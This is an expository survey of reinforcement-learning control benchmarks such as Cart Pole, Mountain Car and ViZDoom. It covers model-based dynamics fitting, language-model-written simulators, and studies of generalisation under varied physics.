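### Fitting Mountain Car without reaching the flag

In Mountain Car, an agent that knows the form of the equation has only two numbers to find:

$$v_{t+1} - v_t = \alpha\,(a_t - 1) + \beta \cos(3x_t)$$

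Suppose the car starts at −0.4 and the agent does nothing for one step. The velocity falls by 0.000906, and $\cos(-1.2)$ is 0.362, so $\beta = -0.0025$. A push on the next step then gives $\alpha = 0.001$. After these two steps, the agent can calculate gravity's pull everywhere on the track, including on the hill it has never climbed. It can also work out that driving straight at the flag fails, and that a car at rest at −0.85 is high enough to reach it. It doesn't need to know about the wall or the speed limit, because a car that turns around at −0.85 reaches neither.

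All of this depends on the agent knowing that the slope follows a cosine. Moore's robot, which predicted from the most similar situation in its memory, would have no memory similar to $x = 0$ until it had been there. A straight line fitted to the slope around the valley floor overestimates gravity's pull by 57% at $x = 0$ and more than fortyfold at the flag, where the ground is nearly level. An agent that learns only locally must therefore drive up the slope, find its prediction wrong, and refit.

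The task is harder if the agent isn't told where the goal is. The flag does not appear in the equation of motion, and the reward is −1 on every step until the car arrives. With a perfect model of the motion, the agent can work out how to reach any point on the track, but it has no reason to prefer one. It needs some incentive to visit unfamiliar states, such as a bonus for novelty. The model still helps, because the agent can plan a route to the far end of the track instead of relying on random pushes to get there.

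An agent that knows both the dynamics and the goal can still fail. Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, gave a planner the true Mountain Car simulator. It averaged −200 over ten episodes, the same as random actions. Before each action, the planner ran 25 simulations and estimated their value by taking random actions for up to 100 steps. Since reaching the flag takes about 120 steps and random pushes mostly cancel out, the simulations probably never reached it, which made every action look equally bad. Reconstructing the dynamics lets an agent solve Mountain Car by calculation instead of exploration, but only if it looks far enough ahead.

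### How much data the methods needed

A model fitted to little data is wrong in places, and a policy trained inside it tends to exploit the errors. PILCO, a method from 2011, addressed this by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions come with error bars that widen away from the recorded data. *Model-Based Policy Search for Automatic Tuning of Multivariate PID Controllers* (2017) describes how PILCO carries this uncertainty forward, approximating the predicted state at every future step by a bell curve. PILCO adjusts the policy to lower the expected cost, runs it on the real system, adds the new data and repeats.

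In PILCO's best-known result, it learned to swing up a pole hanging from a physical cart and then balance it. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) reports that this took a handful of trials, with 17.5 seconds of experience in total. The researchers chose the type of controller and the cost function but gave PILCO no equations for the apparatus. The saving in data required more computation, and *Model-based Path Integral Stochastic Control* (2014) found PILCO the slowest of four methods on a simulated swing-up.

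*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, which replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks trained on the same task and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. PETS has no separate policy. It samples many sequences of actions, predicts their outcomes with the networks, carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, it matched the final performance of SAC and PPO, two leading model-free methods, with 8 and 125 times fewer samples respectively.

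*Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that PETS needed an average of four episodes over three runs to reach a good score on a simpler inverted pendulum. Every model-free method in the comparison needed more than 100. MBPO, which also learns a model, needed 58, so having a model doesn't guarantee that an agent learns in a few episodes. More recently, *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025) used PETS as a testbed for other ways of training its networks, on a continuous version of Cart Pole and two robot tasks.

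SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, produces an equation that a person can read, unlike PILCO and PETS. The researcher supplies a list of candidate terms, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $\cos 3x$. The algorithm fits a weight to each term by least squares, deletes the terms with very small weights, and fits the rest again.

Arora, da Silva and Moss (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with SINDy*, applied SINDy to both tasks. For Cart Pole they recorded a single run of 30 steps, mostly alternating left and right pushes to keep the pole up long enough. The resulting model was approximate, and a policy trained in it needed two more episodes in the real environment. For the continuous Mountain Car, SINDy recovered the equation to four decimal places from one run (100 steps in the paper's text, 50 in its table). The menu of candidate terms included $\cos 3x$, the correct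 form, and the agent also had the reward function.

The method needed 500 times fewer real steps than SAC in Mountain Car, but only 5 times fewer in Cart Pole, because even a model-free agent gets useful feedback there from the start.

The menu of candidate terms matters a great deal. *Learning from Less* (Dixit, Khan and colleagues, 2025) fitted Mountain Car from 75 transitions, and the mean squared error was about 1,700 times as large with only polynomial terms as with trigonometric terms. The whole process required more data than those 75 transitions, however. An agent that had already learned the task collected them, choosing a fifth of its actions at random, so they covered the useful parts of the track.

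Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024), in *SINDy-RL*, started without a trained agent and worked on the harder swing-up task in simulation. They recorded 8,000 random steps, fitted a group of SINDy models, and trained a policy inside them with PPO. They then alternated between collecting 1,000 new steps from the simulator and refitting the models. After the first refit, the policy could swing the pole above the horizontal but not hold it up. The random steps had included few states near upright, and the model put the balance point slightly in the wrong place. By the 25th refit, after roughly 33,000 simulator steps, the policy worked. PPO alone needed about 100 times as many steps.

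The terms available in that experiment could not express the true equations, because the moving cart introduces a fraction that no sum of those terms reproduces. Quadratic terms came close enough, but purely linear terms failed because a single linear rule cannot describe both the hanging and the upright pole. Two methods that fitted neural networks also failed, probably because they needed more data.

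### Mountain Car without the velocity

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, is another way to combine a model with a goal. The agent learns to predict its observations, and the researcher builds the goal in as an expectation, for instance that the car will be at the top of the hill. The agent then acts to make its expectations come true. Three studies applied this to versions of Mountain Car in which the agent receives only a noisy reading of the position and must infer the velocity.

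*Deep Active Inference* (Ueltzhöffer, 2018) used a variant with friction, a stronger engine and a target on the slope at $x = 1$. The agent had a small neural network with memory and expected to be at the target for the last ten of its 30 steps. At first it drove straight at the hill and got stuck, but after about 250 updates it learned to swing backwards. Each update simulated 10,000 agents for 30 steps, so learning this took about 75 million steps, while SINDy needed 100 or fewer to find the equation of the fully observed task.

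Even after 30,000 updates, the model was accurate only along the agent's usual route. When Ueltzhöffer shifted the usual sequence of pushes by ten steps, the model predicted that the car would stay where it was for the first ten steps, despite a strong push to the left. The agent had solved the task without reconstructing the dynamics in general.

In *Bayesian Policy Selection Using Active Inference*, Çatal, Nauta and colleagues (2019) separated learning the model from pursuing the goal. They trained the model on random driving in which each action had a 90% chance of being repeated, so that the actions didn't cancel out and trap the car, as purely random ones do. The model could then predict a whole drive from its first observation. They supplied the goal either by driving the car up the hill themselves five times or by telling the agent which states earn the reward. In both cases, planning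 with the model found routes to the top.

The follow-up, *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference* (Çatal, Verbelen and colleagues, 2020), shows how uncertainty about velocity affects planning. The agent looked 90 steps ahead and could change direction every 30. When the car started with an unknown velocity, driving right at once worked only some of the time, while backing up first was more reliable. A setting in the agent determined whether it took the riskier option. When the car always started at rest, the agent's measure of closeness to the goal still favoured driving right, because backing up scored poorly on every step before the last few. Only the added weight on avoiding uncertainty made the agent reverse first.

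None of the agents in the table had to discover what the task was for.

| Method | Task | Data from the task | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PILCO | Physical swing-up | 17.5 seconds | Cost function |
| PETS | Simulated inverted pendulum | 4 episodes | Reward function |
| SINDy, 2022 | Cart Pole | 30 steps plus 2 episodes | Reward function |
| SINDy, 2022 | Continuous Mountain Car | 50 or 100 steps | Reward function |
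| SINDy-RL | Simulated swing-up | About 33,000 steps | Reward function |
| Deep active inference, 2018 | Mountain Car variant, velocity hidden | About 75 million steps to find the back-swing | Built-in target position |

### Having a language model write the simulator

Dainese and colleagues used a language model to do the fitting. Given a description of the task, it wrote a Python program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, the reward and whether the episode is over. The researchers tested the program on recorded transitions, usually from ten episodes of at most 100 steps, and gave its errors to the language model to correct. With both language models they tried, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, the final programs for Cart Pole and Mountain Car reproduced every recorded transition.

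This is weaker evidence of reconstruction than it seems, because the descriptions came from Gymnasium's documentation, which includes the two update equations for Mountain Car. For Cart Pole, Dainese and colleagues noticed that the programs contained constants from code available online. They tested for this kind of recall with an unpublished variant of a small grid game. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote a perfect program for this game when given 50 attempts, and planning with it worked as well as planning with the true game. After ten attempts, the program was 71% accurate, and planning with it achieved only 31% of the possible gain over random play. The errors often concerned how episodes end. Endings are rare in the recordings, but they are where the reward is given.

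Matching all the recorded transitions doesn't guarantee good play either. In one of the paper's tables, a planner using GPT-4 Turbo's Cart Pole program averaged 310 steps, against 494 with the true simulator, although the two scores are almost equal in another table.

The approach has since become a research area of its own. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) explains that it is appealing because a program gives the same answer every time, which makes it easier to check than a language model that predicts each step itself. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) compares its own method with six others on four continuous control tasks. As a baseline, it includes a program that always predicts that nothing will change. On one of the tasks, moving a cube, planning with this program succeeds fairly often because the planner's first guess already heads for the goal, so success on that task doesn't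 prove that a model is good.

Other recent work suggests that planning may not be the best use of such code. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model writes the controller directly. The paper reports a score of +18 on the video game Pong for this approach, against −17 and −19 for two methods that plan through a written simulator. *ProDVI* (2026) uses written dynamics only to give a learning agent's value network a head start, then discards them, so the program can be useful without being accurate.

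### Removing the conditions one at a time

Cart Pole and Mountain Car have few variables, all of which the agent can observe. Their rules are smooth and unchanging, and data is easy to collect. Each of these properties contributes to the results above.

The number of variables matters most for methods that choose from a list of candidate terms. Four variables give 15 possible terms up to second order. The simulated humanoid robot's 376 observed numbers give 71,253, and each term needs a weight for each number the model predicts. Language models don't need such a list, but in 2024 GPT-4 Turbo's program for the humanoid was only 43% accurate, and planning with it did little better than acting at random. GPT-4 Turbo is now well out of date, and its program was written without access to a physics engine, which Dainese and colleagues suggest adding.

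Hiding the velocities in Cart Pole does surprisingly little harm as long as the readings are exact. Three successive angles contain the same information:

$$\theta_{t+1} - 2\theta_t + \theta_{t-1} = 0.0004\,(15.8\,\theta_{t-1} - 1.46\,F_{t-1})$$

Without noise, the agent can still fit both coefficients from a few steps. A push of 10 contributes only 0.006 radians to the right-hand side. If each angle reading is off by a typical 0.01 radians, or about half a degree, the error on the left-hand side is about 0.024 radians, four times the effect the agent is trying to measure. It then has to average over many steps, or learn to filter the noise as the active-inference agents did. Noise also slows the fit when the agent observes the velocities. With a typical error of 0.01 radians per second in the angular velocity, the agent needs on the order of a hundred steps near upright to find the gravity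 coefficient to within 10%.

A few observations can sometimes stand in for a much larger state. Zolman and colleagues also trained an agent to reduce the drag on a cylinder in flowing fluid. The agent saw only the lift force and its rate of change, although the simulator tracks thousands of numbers. After 4,600 steps, one agent using fitted equations cut the drag by 8.7%, close to the 8.9% that the best PPO agent reached after 100,000 steps. But results varied widely over 20 runs, and the worst quarter did poorly. For games that hide part of their state, *Mind-Studio* (2026) has a language model write a simulator from the transitions that reveal most about the rules, then tests the simulator on transitions that were not used to write it.

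Smooth dynamics let a model fitted in one region predict another. The wall in Mountain Car breaks this smoothness, so an agent that has never hit the wall will predict that the car passes through it. One wall is easy to avoid or to learn, but a walking robot meets a new discontinuity every time a foot touches the ground. Recht, a co-author of the 2018 study of linear policies, argues in the blog series *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning* that legged movement is hard because of these contacts. MuJoCo, the simulator used in many robot benchmarks, smooths the contacts to run faster, which Recht thinks is part of why the benchmarks are easy.

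If the rules change, old data become misleading. For example, doubling the length of Cart Pole's pole halves both coefficients of its angular acceleration. Two new transitions would be enough to find the new values if the agent noticed the change and discarded its old data. If it instead adds ten new transitions to a thousand old ones and refits, the estimate barely changes. A simulator written as code has a similar weakness, because a person or program must rewrite it when the rules change.

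By contrast, a model is more valuable when data are slow to collect. In the cylinder task, collecting the 4,000 steps for one policy update took over four hours in the full simulator and 12 seconds in the fitted model. But slow data collection also gives the agent fewer chances to correct the model when it is wrong. PILCO's result with 17.5 seconds of data from a physical machine shows that learning can still succeed when the system is small and the method tracks the model's uncertainty.

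### Recht's proposal for a better benchmark

Recht concluded from the success of simple linear policies that the field needed something better than the MuJoCo tasks, and "more than the Mountain Car". Recht suggested LQR with unknown dynamics, in which the tester picks the matrices $A$ and $B$ and keeps them secret. The agent must control the system at the lowest cost while learning how it behaves.

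Recht gives two reasons. New instances are easy to create, which makes it harder to tune an algorithm to a few familiar tasks. The limits of achievable performance are also easy to understand, because the tester knows $A$ and $B$ and can compute the lowest possible cost exactly. Comparing the agent's cost with this minimum shows how much the agent lost by not knowing the dynamics. The "solved" thresholds in OpenAI Gym are not based on a calculation of the best possible performance.

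The proposal keeps most of the conditions that make Cart Pole easy. The tester can add variables and noise, but the dynamics stay linear and fixed, and the agent observes the whole state. The penalty also rises steadily with distance from the target, so the agent always gets feedback it can use to improve. An algorithm could perform close to the optimum on every instance of this test and still never reach the flag in Mountain Car.

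## Do small control tasks test generalisation?

Recht's proposed test would use new dynamics in every trial. The standard versions of Cart Pole and Mountain Car keep the same dynamics throughout, so they test only generalisation to new starting states, which is the mildest kind. The Farama Foundation's version of Mountain Car has an option to widen the narrow range of starting positions, but no documented option changes the engine or the slope.

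Both tasks test generalisation once researchers change the constants in the equations of motion. In Cart Pole, they can vary the force of a push and the length and mass of the pole. In Mountain Car, they can vary the strength of the engine and of gravity.

### Overfitting to a benchmark

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011), in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, made an early and detailed case for testing on many sampled environments. They worried mainly about the designers of learning algorithms, who can try any number of settings on a public simulator. Each trial builds knowledge of that simulator into the algorithm. In the extreme case, an "algorithm" that plays the best Mountain Car policy from its first step beats every algorithm that actually learns. The formula that topped OpenAI's leaderboard for continuous Mountain Car came close to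 this.

Their remedy was a "generalized environment", a set of related environments, each with a probability of being sampled. The designer tunes the algorithm on some samples, and an evaluator tests it on fresh ones. In the open version, everyone knows the distribution. In the secret version, the designer gets only a fixed set of samples for tuning, and a third party keeps the rest hidden. Secrecy gives better protection but is hard to maintain for years, so it suits competitions more than long-term comparisons. Reinforcement-learning competitions had already used a helicopter task in which the wind changed from trial to trial.

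Whiteson and colleagues used the open method on Mountain Car and two other tasks to evaluate an agent that adjusts itself to the range of values it observes. This ability is useless in a single familiar environment, because the designer can look up the range. They therefore rescaled, shifted and distorted the observations differently in each environment, and added random disturbances to the motion. After tuning on 25 environments, they ran each agent on 100 new ones. The adaptive agent clearly beat one with a fixed, very wide range, and did about as well as one given the exact range in advance. They acknowledged that they had designed the distribution of environments to favour adaptation. They wanted to show that testing on many environments can detect an advantage that testing on one would miss.

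The agents in that experiment learned from scratch for 70,000 steps in each test environment, so the experiment tested the learning algorithm. Most later studies instead train a policy, stop the learning, and then test the fixed policy under new physics.

Whiteson and colleagues also warned against averaging returns across environments. Mountain Car's reward of −1 per step could just as well be −1,000, and multiplying the rewards in a few environments can reverse which of two agents has the higher average. They suggested instead counting how often one agent beats the other in the same environment.

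### Fixed, random and extreme physics

Packer and colleagues avoided the problem of reward scales by measuring success rates. For Cart Pole and Mountain Car, they applied the usual "solved" thresholds of 195 and 110 steps to individual episodes. The other four tasks were Acrobot, Pendulum and two simulated robots, the half-cheetah and the one-legged Hopper, both of which had to walk 20 metres. Success rates also stay comparable when the physics changes. A heavier robot uses more energy and so earns a different return, but it still has to walk 20 metres to succeed.

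Each task had three versions. The fixed version kept the standard constants. The random version drew new constants for every episode from a range around the standard values, and the extreme version drew them from intervals on either side of that range.

| Constant | Fixed | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole: force of a push | 10 | 5 to 15 | 1 to 5, or 15 to 20 |
| Cart Pole: half the pole's length | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.05 to 0.25, or 0.75 to 1 |
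| Cart Pole: mass of the pole | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.05, or 0.5 to 1 |
| Mountain Car: engine force | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.0005, or 0.005 to 0.01 |
| Mountain Car: "mass" | 0.0025 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.0005 to 0.001, or 0.005 to 0.01 |

The default "mass" in Mountain Car is the number labelled gravity in the Farama Foundation's equation. Raising it increases the downhill pull but doesn't change the effect of the engine.

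Packer and colleagues trained agents on each version and tested them on all three, usually with 15,000 training episodes and 1,000 test episodes. They chose each algorithm's settings by its success on the version it had trained on, so they did not tune it to unfamiliar physics. "Default" is the success rate after training and testing on the fixed version, and "interpolation" is the rate after training and testing on the random one. "Extrapolation" combines three rates in a geometric mean:

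$$\text{Extrapolation} = \left(p_{\text{fixed}\to\text{random}} \times p_{\text{fixed}\to\text{extreme}} \times p_{\text{random}\to\text{extreme}}\right)^{1/3}$$

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90%, 80% and 30% of episodes in these three tests. The ordinary average is about 67%, but the geometric mean is 60%, because it is lower when results are uneven. If the last rate were zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the other two were.

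The table shows the percentage success rates of two standard algorithms with memoryless networks. A2C, like PPO, adjusts its policy directly and also learns a value estimate.

| Task | A2C default | A2C interp. | A2C extrap. | PPO default | PPO interp. | PPO extrap. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 100 | 100 | 93.6 | 100 | 100 | 86.2 |
| Mountain Car | 79.8 | 84.1 | 89.7 | 100.0 | 84.1 | 90.2 |
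| Acrobot | 88.5 | 72.9 | 66.6 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 64.9 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 99.9 | 90.3 | 0 | 31.8 | 0 |
| Half-cheetah | 85.1 | 92.0 | 40.5 | 96.6 | 95.0 | 38.5 |
| Hopper | 15.5 | 11.0 | 1.6 | 85.5 | 39.7 | 10.4 |
| Average | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |

Extrapolation was harder than interpolation on average, and much harder for the robots. But the size of the drop depends partly on the design, because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle on the random one and fail on the extreme one.

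By that standard, Cart Pole was surprisingly easy, and its equations suggest why. A push can stop a motionless pole from falling only up to a certain tilt $\theta$, given by

$$\tan\theta = \frac{F}{(m_c + m_p)\,g}$$

This tilt is about 19 degrees with the weakest push and the heaviest pole in the random range. The episode ends at 12 degrees, so the motor can always recover a motionless pole in time, and the simple rule of pushing in the direction of the fall still works. In the extreme range, with a push of 1 and a pole of mass 1, the tilt is only about 3 degrees. Episodes can start with nearly that much tilt, so some may be impossible for any agent to save.

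### Why extreme physics can be easier

On Mountain Car, PPO succeeded in more episodes on extrapolation (90.2%) than on interpolation (84.1%), the opposite of the expected order. Packer and colleagues suspected that the extreme version contained many easy cases, in which a strong push takes the car up the hill in a few steps. To check, they mapped the rewards of trained agents against the two constants, and the rewards were indeed higher in the extreme regions.

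The table of ranges shows why this happened. The interval for extremely strong engines is more than 12 times as wide as the one for extremely weak engines, so sampling evenly across both gives an extremely strong engine about 93% of the time. By the energy estimate used earlier, a car on the valley floor can drive straight to the flag if its engine constant is at least 0.72 times the gravity constant. The standard ratio is 0.4, but about 63% of the random settings and about 81% of the extreme ones meet the condition.

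PPO with a recurrent network, which has memory, never succeeded on the standard Mountain Car, yet it scored 63.4% when Packer and colleagues trained and tested it on the random version. An agent that always pushed right would score about the same. The recurrent agent probably did better on the random version because widening the range of physics left most episodes without the difficulty that makes Mountain Car interesting.

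### Do plain algorithms generalise best?

Packer and colleagues tested A2C and PPO alone and combined with two methods designed for generalisation. EPOpt trains a policy to work even in bad conditions. It runs 100 episodes at a time and, after an initial phase, learns only from the worst ten. RL² trains an agent to adapt, using a recurrent network that also receives the previous action and reward. The network keeps its memory for two episodes in the same environment, so the agent can learn the physics in the first and use it in the second.

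According to the abstract, the key finding is that plain algorithms generalised better than these specialised methods. The averages, again in per cent, support this for only three of the four combinations.

| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt-A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt-PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
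| RL²-A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL²-PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

EPOpt-PPO beat plain PPO on both measures of generalisation and had the best interpolation score. Plain A2C had the best extrapolation score, but its 4.4-point lead over EPOpt-PPO is smaller than the typical variation between EPOpt-PPO's runs. The paper acknowledges in its conclusion that EPOpt can improve on PPO.

Much of EPOpt-PPO's advantage over plain PPO comes from Pendulum, where PPO failed to learn even the standard version of the task. Without Pendulum, the gap shrinks from 14.6 points to 8.4 on interpolation, and from 10.9 to 2.1 on extrapolation. EPOpt-PPO still interpolated twice as well as PPO on Hopper, but it extrapolated worse on Cart Pole. Packer and colleagues noticed that EPOpt helped on the three tasks with continuous actions, but three tasks and one base algorithm are weak evidence that this holds generally.

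The low scores of the other combinations are weak evidence about generalisation, because the agents often failed to learn even the standard task. RL²-PPO had a default score of zero on four of the six tasks. When each environment lasted for one episode instead of two, RL²-A2C's average default score rose from 45.8% to 66.8%, so the longer memory that was supposed to help it adapt seems mainly to have made training harder. The experiment does support the claim that plain algorithms can interpolate fairly well if they train on varied physics.

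### When an agent must work out the physics

Varying the constants makes a fully observed task partially observed. In Cart Pole, the agent still receives the same four numbers, but it can't predict from them what happens next without knowing the length of the pole. In principle, memory helps, because the agent can infer the missing constants from a couple of recorded steps.

*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) proves that a policy that sees only the state can be optimal in every environment of a collection only if no shared state requires different actions in different environments. Mountain Car doesn't meet this condition when engine strength varies. A car rolling left past position −0.85 should start pushing right if its engine has the standard strength, but should continue left if its engine is much weaker. An agent that ignores the difference can still reach the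 flag, though more slowly, by always pushing in the direction the car is moving. A high success rate under varied physics may therefore mean that the agent has found a rule that works well enough across the variations, without inferring anything about the environment. The 2026 paper *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* takes its title from this problem.

Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues also built CARL, a library of familiar tasks with adjustable physics. In *CARL* (2021), they complained that researchers were already testing generalisation on Cart Pole, but with different pole lengths in each paper, so nobody could compare the results. The library's first version had 131 adjustable features across its tasks, nearly all of which affected the dynamics.

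One of their experiments used Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft. The agent trained with gravities centred on that of Mars, then attempted landings on other bodies. It crashed least often on Pluto, although Pluto's gravity lay outside the main training range, because low gravity leaves more time to land. It wasted fuel there, probably because it had trained for harder landings. On Earth and Neptune it sometimes landed safely but crashed more often. As in Mountain Car, the direction of the change mattered as well as its size.

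A low success rate is ambiguous if some settings are impossible. The 2022 paper therefore proposes comparing an agent with the best achievable return in each environment:

$$\text{Optimality gap} = \mathbb{E}_c\left[G_c^{*} - G_c\right]$$

Here $c$ is the setting of the constants, $G_c$ is the agent's return and $G_c^{*}$ is the best possible return. Since the best possible return is usually unknown, Benjamins and colleagues estimated it by training a separate specialist agent for each setting. On Cart Pole they used 64 pole lengths from the same range as Packer's random version. A general agent that trained on all 64 without being told the length completed about 40% fewer episodes than the specialists.

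A2C had scored 100% in Packer's test over that range of lengths, with force and mass varying too. The two studies used different learning algorithms and measures of success, so they don't contradict each other. But Packer's result shows that one policy can cover the whole range, at least to the 195-step standard. The gap in the CARL experiment is therefore probably due more to difficulty in training than to a limit on what a single policy can do.

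Telling the agent the constants has had mixed results. In the 2022 experiments, it helped a simulated walker considerably when the viscosity of its surroundings varied, but made no meaningful difference to the average score on Pendulum with varying length. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) used CARL's Pendulum with varying gravity, length and mass. Agents that received the true values, or estimated them from recent steps, did markedly better than an agent that ignored them.

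*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) used a cart-and-pole task to compare a plain learner with two methods for generalising from small variations. All three did about equally well when the masses changed. One of the two methods did best when the pole's length changed, and the plain learner did best when gravity changed. But training had varied each constant by only 0.1, so the gravity test used values far outside the training range.

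Researchers still use Cart Pole for such tests. In the main experiments of *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026), agents train on seven pole lengths between 0.35 and 0.75 metres. They are then tested on lengths between those seven, on much shorter poles of 0.06 to 0.12 metres, and on much longer ones of 0.92 to 1.32 metres. This separates interpolation from extrapolation in each direction, so good results on easy long poles can't hide failures on short ones. The ranges differ from those of Packer and CARL, so results are still hard to compare across papers. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) varies the breadth of the training range to find out how much variety helps. The position paper *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that telling agents about their environment is effective,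 but that the field still lacks a principled understanding of how agents should use the information.

### Tightening the limits midway

In *On Predictive Planning and Counterfactual Learning in Active Inference*, Paul, Isomura and Razi (2024) changed Cart Pole after 100 episodes by halving the permitted tilt, to 6 degrees, and the permitted distance from the centre, to 1.2 units. The agents kept learning after the change.

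Paul and colleagues compared agents that plan ahead with one that learns directly which action to take in each state and adjusts its habits according to a running measure of risk. The direct learner did better both before and after the limits were tightened. Its measure of risk jumped at the change, then fell as its performance improved. They suggest that more frequent failures gave it more feedback, but say the improvement needs further investigation. On a maze with 900 positions, however, a planning agent learned the route within about ten episodes, much faster than the direct learner.

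This experiment changed only the conditions for failure and kept the physics of the cart and pole the same, so a correct model of their motion would have remained correct. A policy that already kept the pole within 6 degrees and the cart within 1.2 units would have had nothing to learn. The experiment tests whether an agent can recover with further training after the rule becomes stricter, which is easier than coping with new physics at the first attempt.

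### The case for small, fast tests

Small tasks can be useful even if they don't test generalisation, because researchers can use them to isolate one ability at a time and can afford to repeat an experiment until the result is clear. In *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) present bsuite, a collection of such tasks, which they compare to the unit tests programmers use to check individual parts of a program. They think a good experiment should target one issue, remove distractions, challenge the agent, allow gradual increases in difficulty and finish within 30 minutes on an ordinary processor. In August 2019, a full evaluation on bsuite of DQN, a form of Q-learning with a deep neural network, cost less than $6.

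In one experiment, the agent sees a single bit of information at the start and must recall it many steps later. A2C with a recurrent network did well up to 30 steps but no better than chance beyond that, because its training method traced errors back through only 30 steps. DQN, which had no memory, failed whenever it had to remember anything. A low score on a complex game would not have identified either weakness so precisely.

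In bsuite, Osband and colleagues class Cart Pole and Mountain Car as "basic" tasks, which check a level of competence that every general agent should have. DQN does well on them but very badly on the memory and exploration tests. Other versions of the two tasks add noise to the reward or multiply it by factors from 0.01 to 100, but the physics never changes, so a good bsuite score on Cart Pole is no evidence that the agent can handle a longer pole. The suite lists "generalization" among the issues these tasks test, but there the word means learning efficiently from the data the agent collects.

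In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) asked whether small tasks would have led to the same conclusions as the large study that introduced Rainbow, an agent that combines DQN with six improvements. That study tested Rainbow on 57 Atari games. Obando-Ceron and Castro estimated that five runs per game, at five days per run, would take 34,200 hours on a graphics processor, before any tuning. They repeated the comparisons on Cart Pole, Mountain Car, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, where the slowest training run took under two hours on an ordinary processor.

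The results were inconclusive with ten runs per method but became clear with a hundred, which narrowed the margin of error by a factor of about three. They supported the original study's main conclusion that combining all the improvements gives the best agent overall. However, learning the whole distribution of possible returns, which had helped on Atari, could hurt performance on Acrobot when it was the only improvement added to DQN, and removing it from Rainbow could improve performance on Mountain Car.

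With little computation, the small tasks also produced a new finding that larger tasks later confirmed. DQN usually learns with an error formula that limits the influence of large errors. Obando-Ceron and Castro found that the plain squared error worked much better on every small task they tried. They then tested it on 60 Atari games, where squared error with Adam, a newer method for adjusting the network's weights, was far better than the original combination.

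That last step was necessary, because other findings from the small tasks did not carry over. When Obando-Ceron and Castro gave Rainbow a different way of representing possible returns, it did worse on the four control tasks but better on most of five miniature Atari games. They suspect the new representation suits networks that process images, which the control tasks don't need. They say they are not calling for less emphasis on large benchmarks, and Osband and colleagues do not offer bsuite as a replacement for such benchmarks.

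The gap is harder to close when the target is a physical system. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that someone who wants to control such a system usually has no set of similar ones to practise on. They could tune the algorithm on simulated tasks that resemble the system, but this was not standard practice, and it was unclear whether the tuning would carry over to the real one.

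## What changes when the agent sees a 3D world in first person?

Going from Cart Pole to Doom changes several things at once. The agent receives an image instead of a few numbers. The image shows only what is in front of the agent, so the agent may have to remember what it saw earlier. Rewards can be hard to find or arrive long after the actions that earned them. In some modes, the game keeps running while the agent decides. None of these difficulties is unique to 3D worlds. For example, Mountain Car's reward is hard to find, although its state is only two numbers. To find out why an agent does badly in Doom, researchers have to vary these factors separately.

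### Why Doom?

Researchers had used first-person shooters before 2016, but their programs received information such as the positions of walls and enemies, which human players have to work out from the screen. Kempka and colleagues wanted agents to play from the image alone. They compared seven games, looking for one with open source code, high speed, full control over timing, support for low resolutions and easy tools for building levels. Half-Life 2 and Unreal Tournament 2004 gave no direct access to the screen image, Quake III had no scripting, and Doom 3 was large and complex.

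Doom's age helps make it fast to simulate. The game dates from 1993, takes up 40 megabytes and still uses low-resolution textures. It can draw its images on the main processor, so a program can read them without fetching them from a graphics card. ViZDoom renders nearly 7,000 low-resolution frames per second on one processor core. A person plays at 35 frames per second, so an hour of play takes about 18 seconds to simulate, not counting the time the agent needs to choose actions and learn.

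Kempka and colleagues call the world "pseudo-3D or 2.5D". Levels in the original game are floor plans with varying heights, so one room can't sit above another. Walls still block the view, and objects look larger as the player approaches.

### What the agent receives and controls

The agent acts by pressing combinations of keyboard buttons or by moving the mouse. It receives the screen image and, if the researcher chooses, numbers such as health and ammunition. Each task is a "scenario", which combines a map with rules, rewards, allowed actions and ending conditions. Researchers can build new scenarios with visual editors and a scripting language that Doom players had already developed. They can also match the difficulty to the algorithm being tested.

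In the synchronous mode, the game waits for the agent's next action, so a slow agent is not at a disadvantage, and the same actions always lead to the same result. In the asynchronous mode, the game runs at 35 frames per second without waiting, so an agent that takes a tenth of a second to choose an action falls about three frames behind. Each mode also has a spectator version, in which a person plays and the agent watches. Kempka and colleagues recommend the synchronous mode for reinforcement learning, but an agent trained and tested in it has not had to act in real time. In 2016, multiplayer games, for up to eight people or programs, ran only in the asynchronous mode.

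ViZDoom can also supply a depth image, which gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows. This image can stand in for a robot's distance sensors, or help test whether an agent can learn to locate objects from ordinary images.

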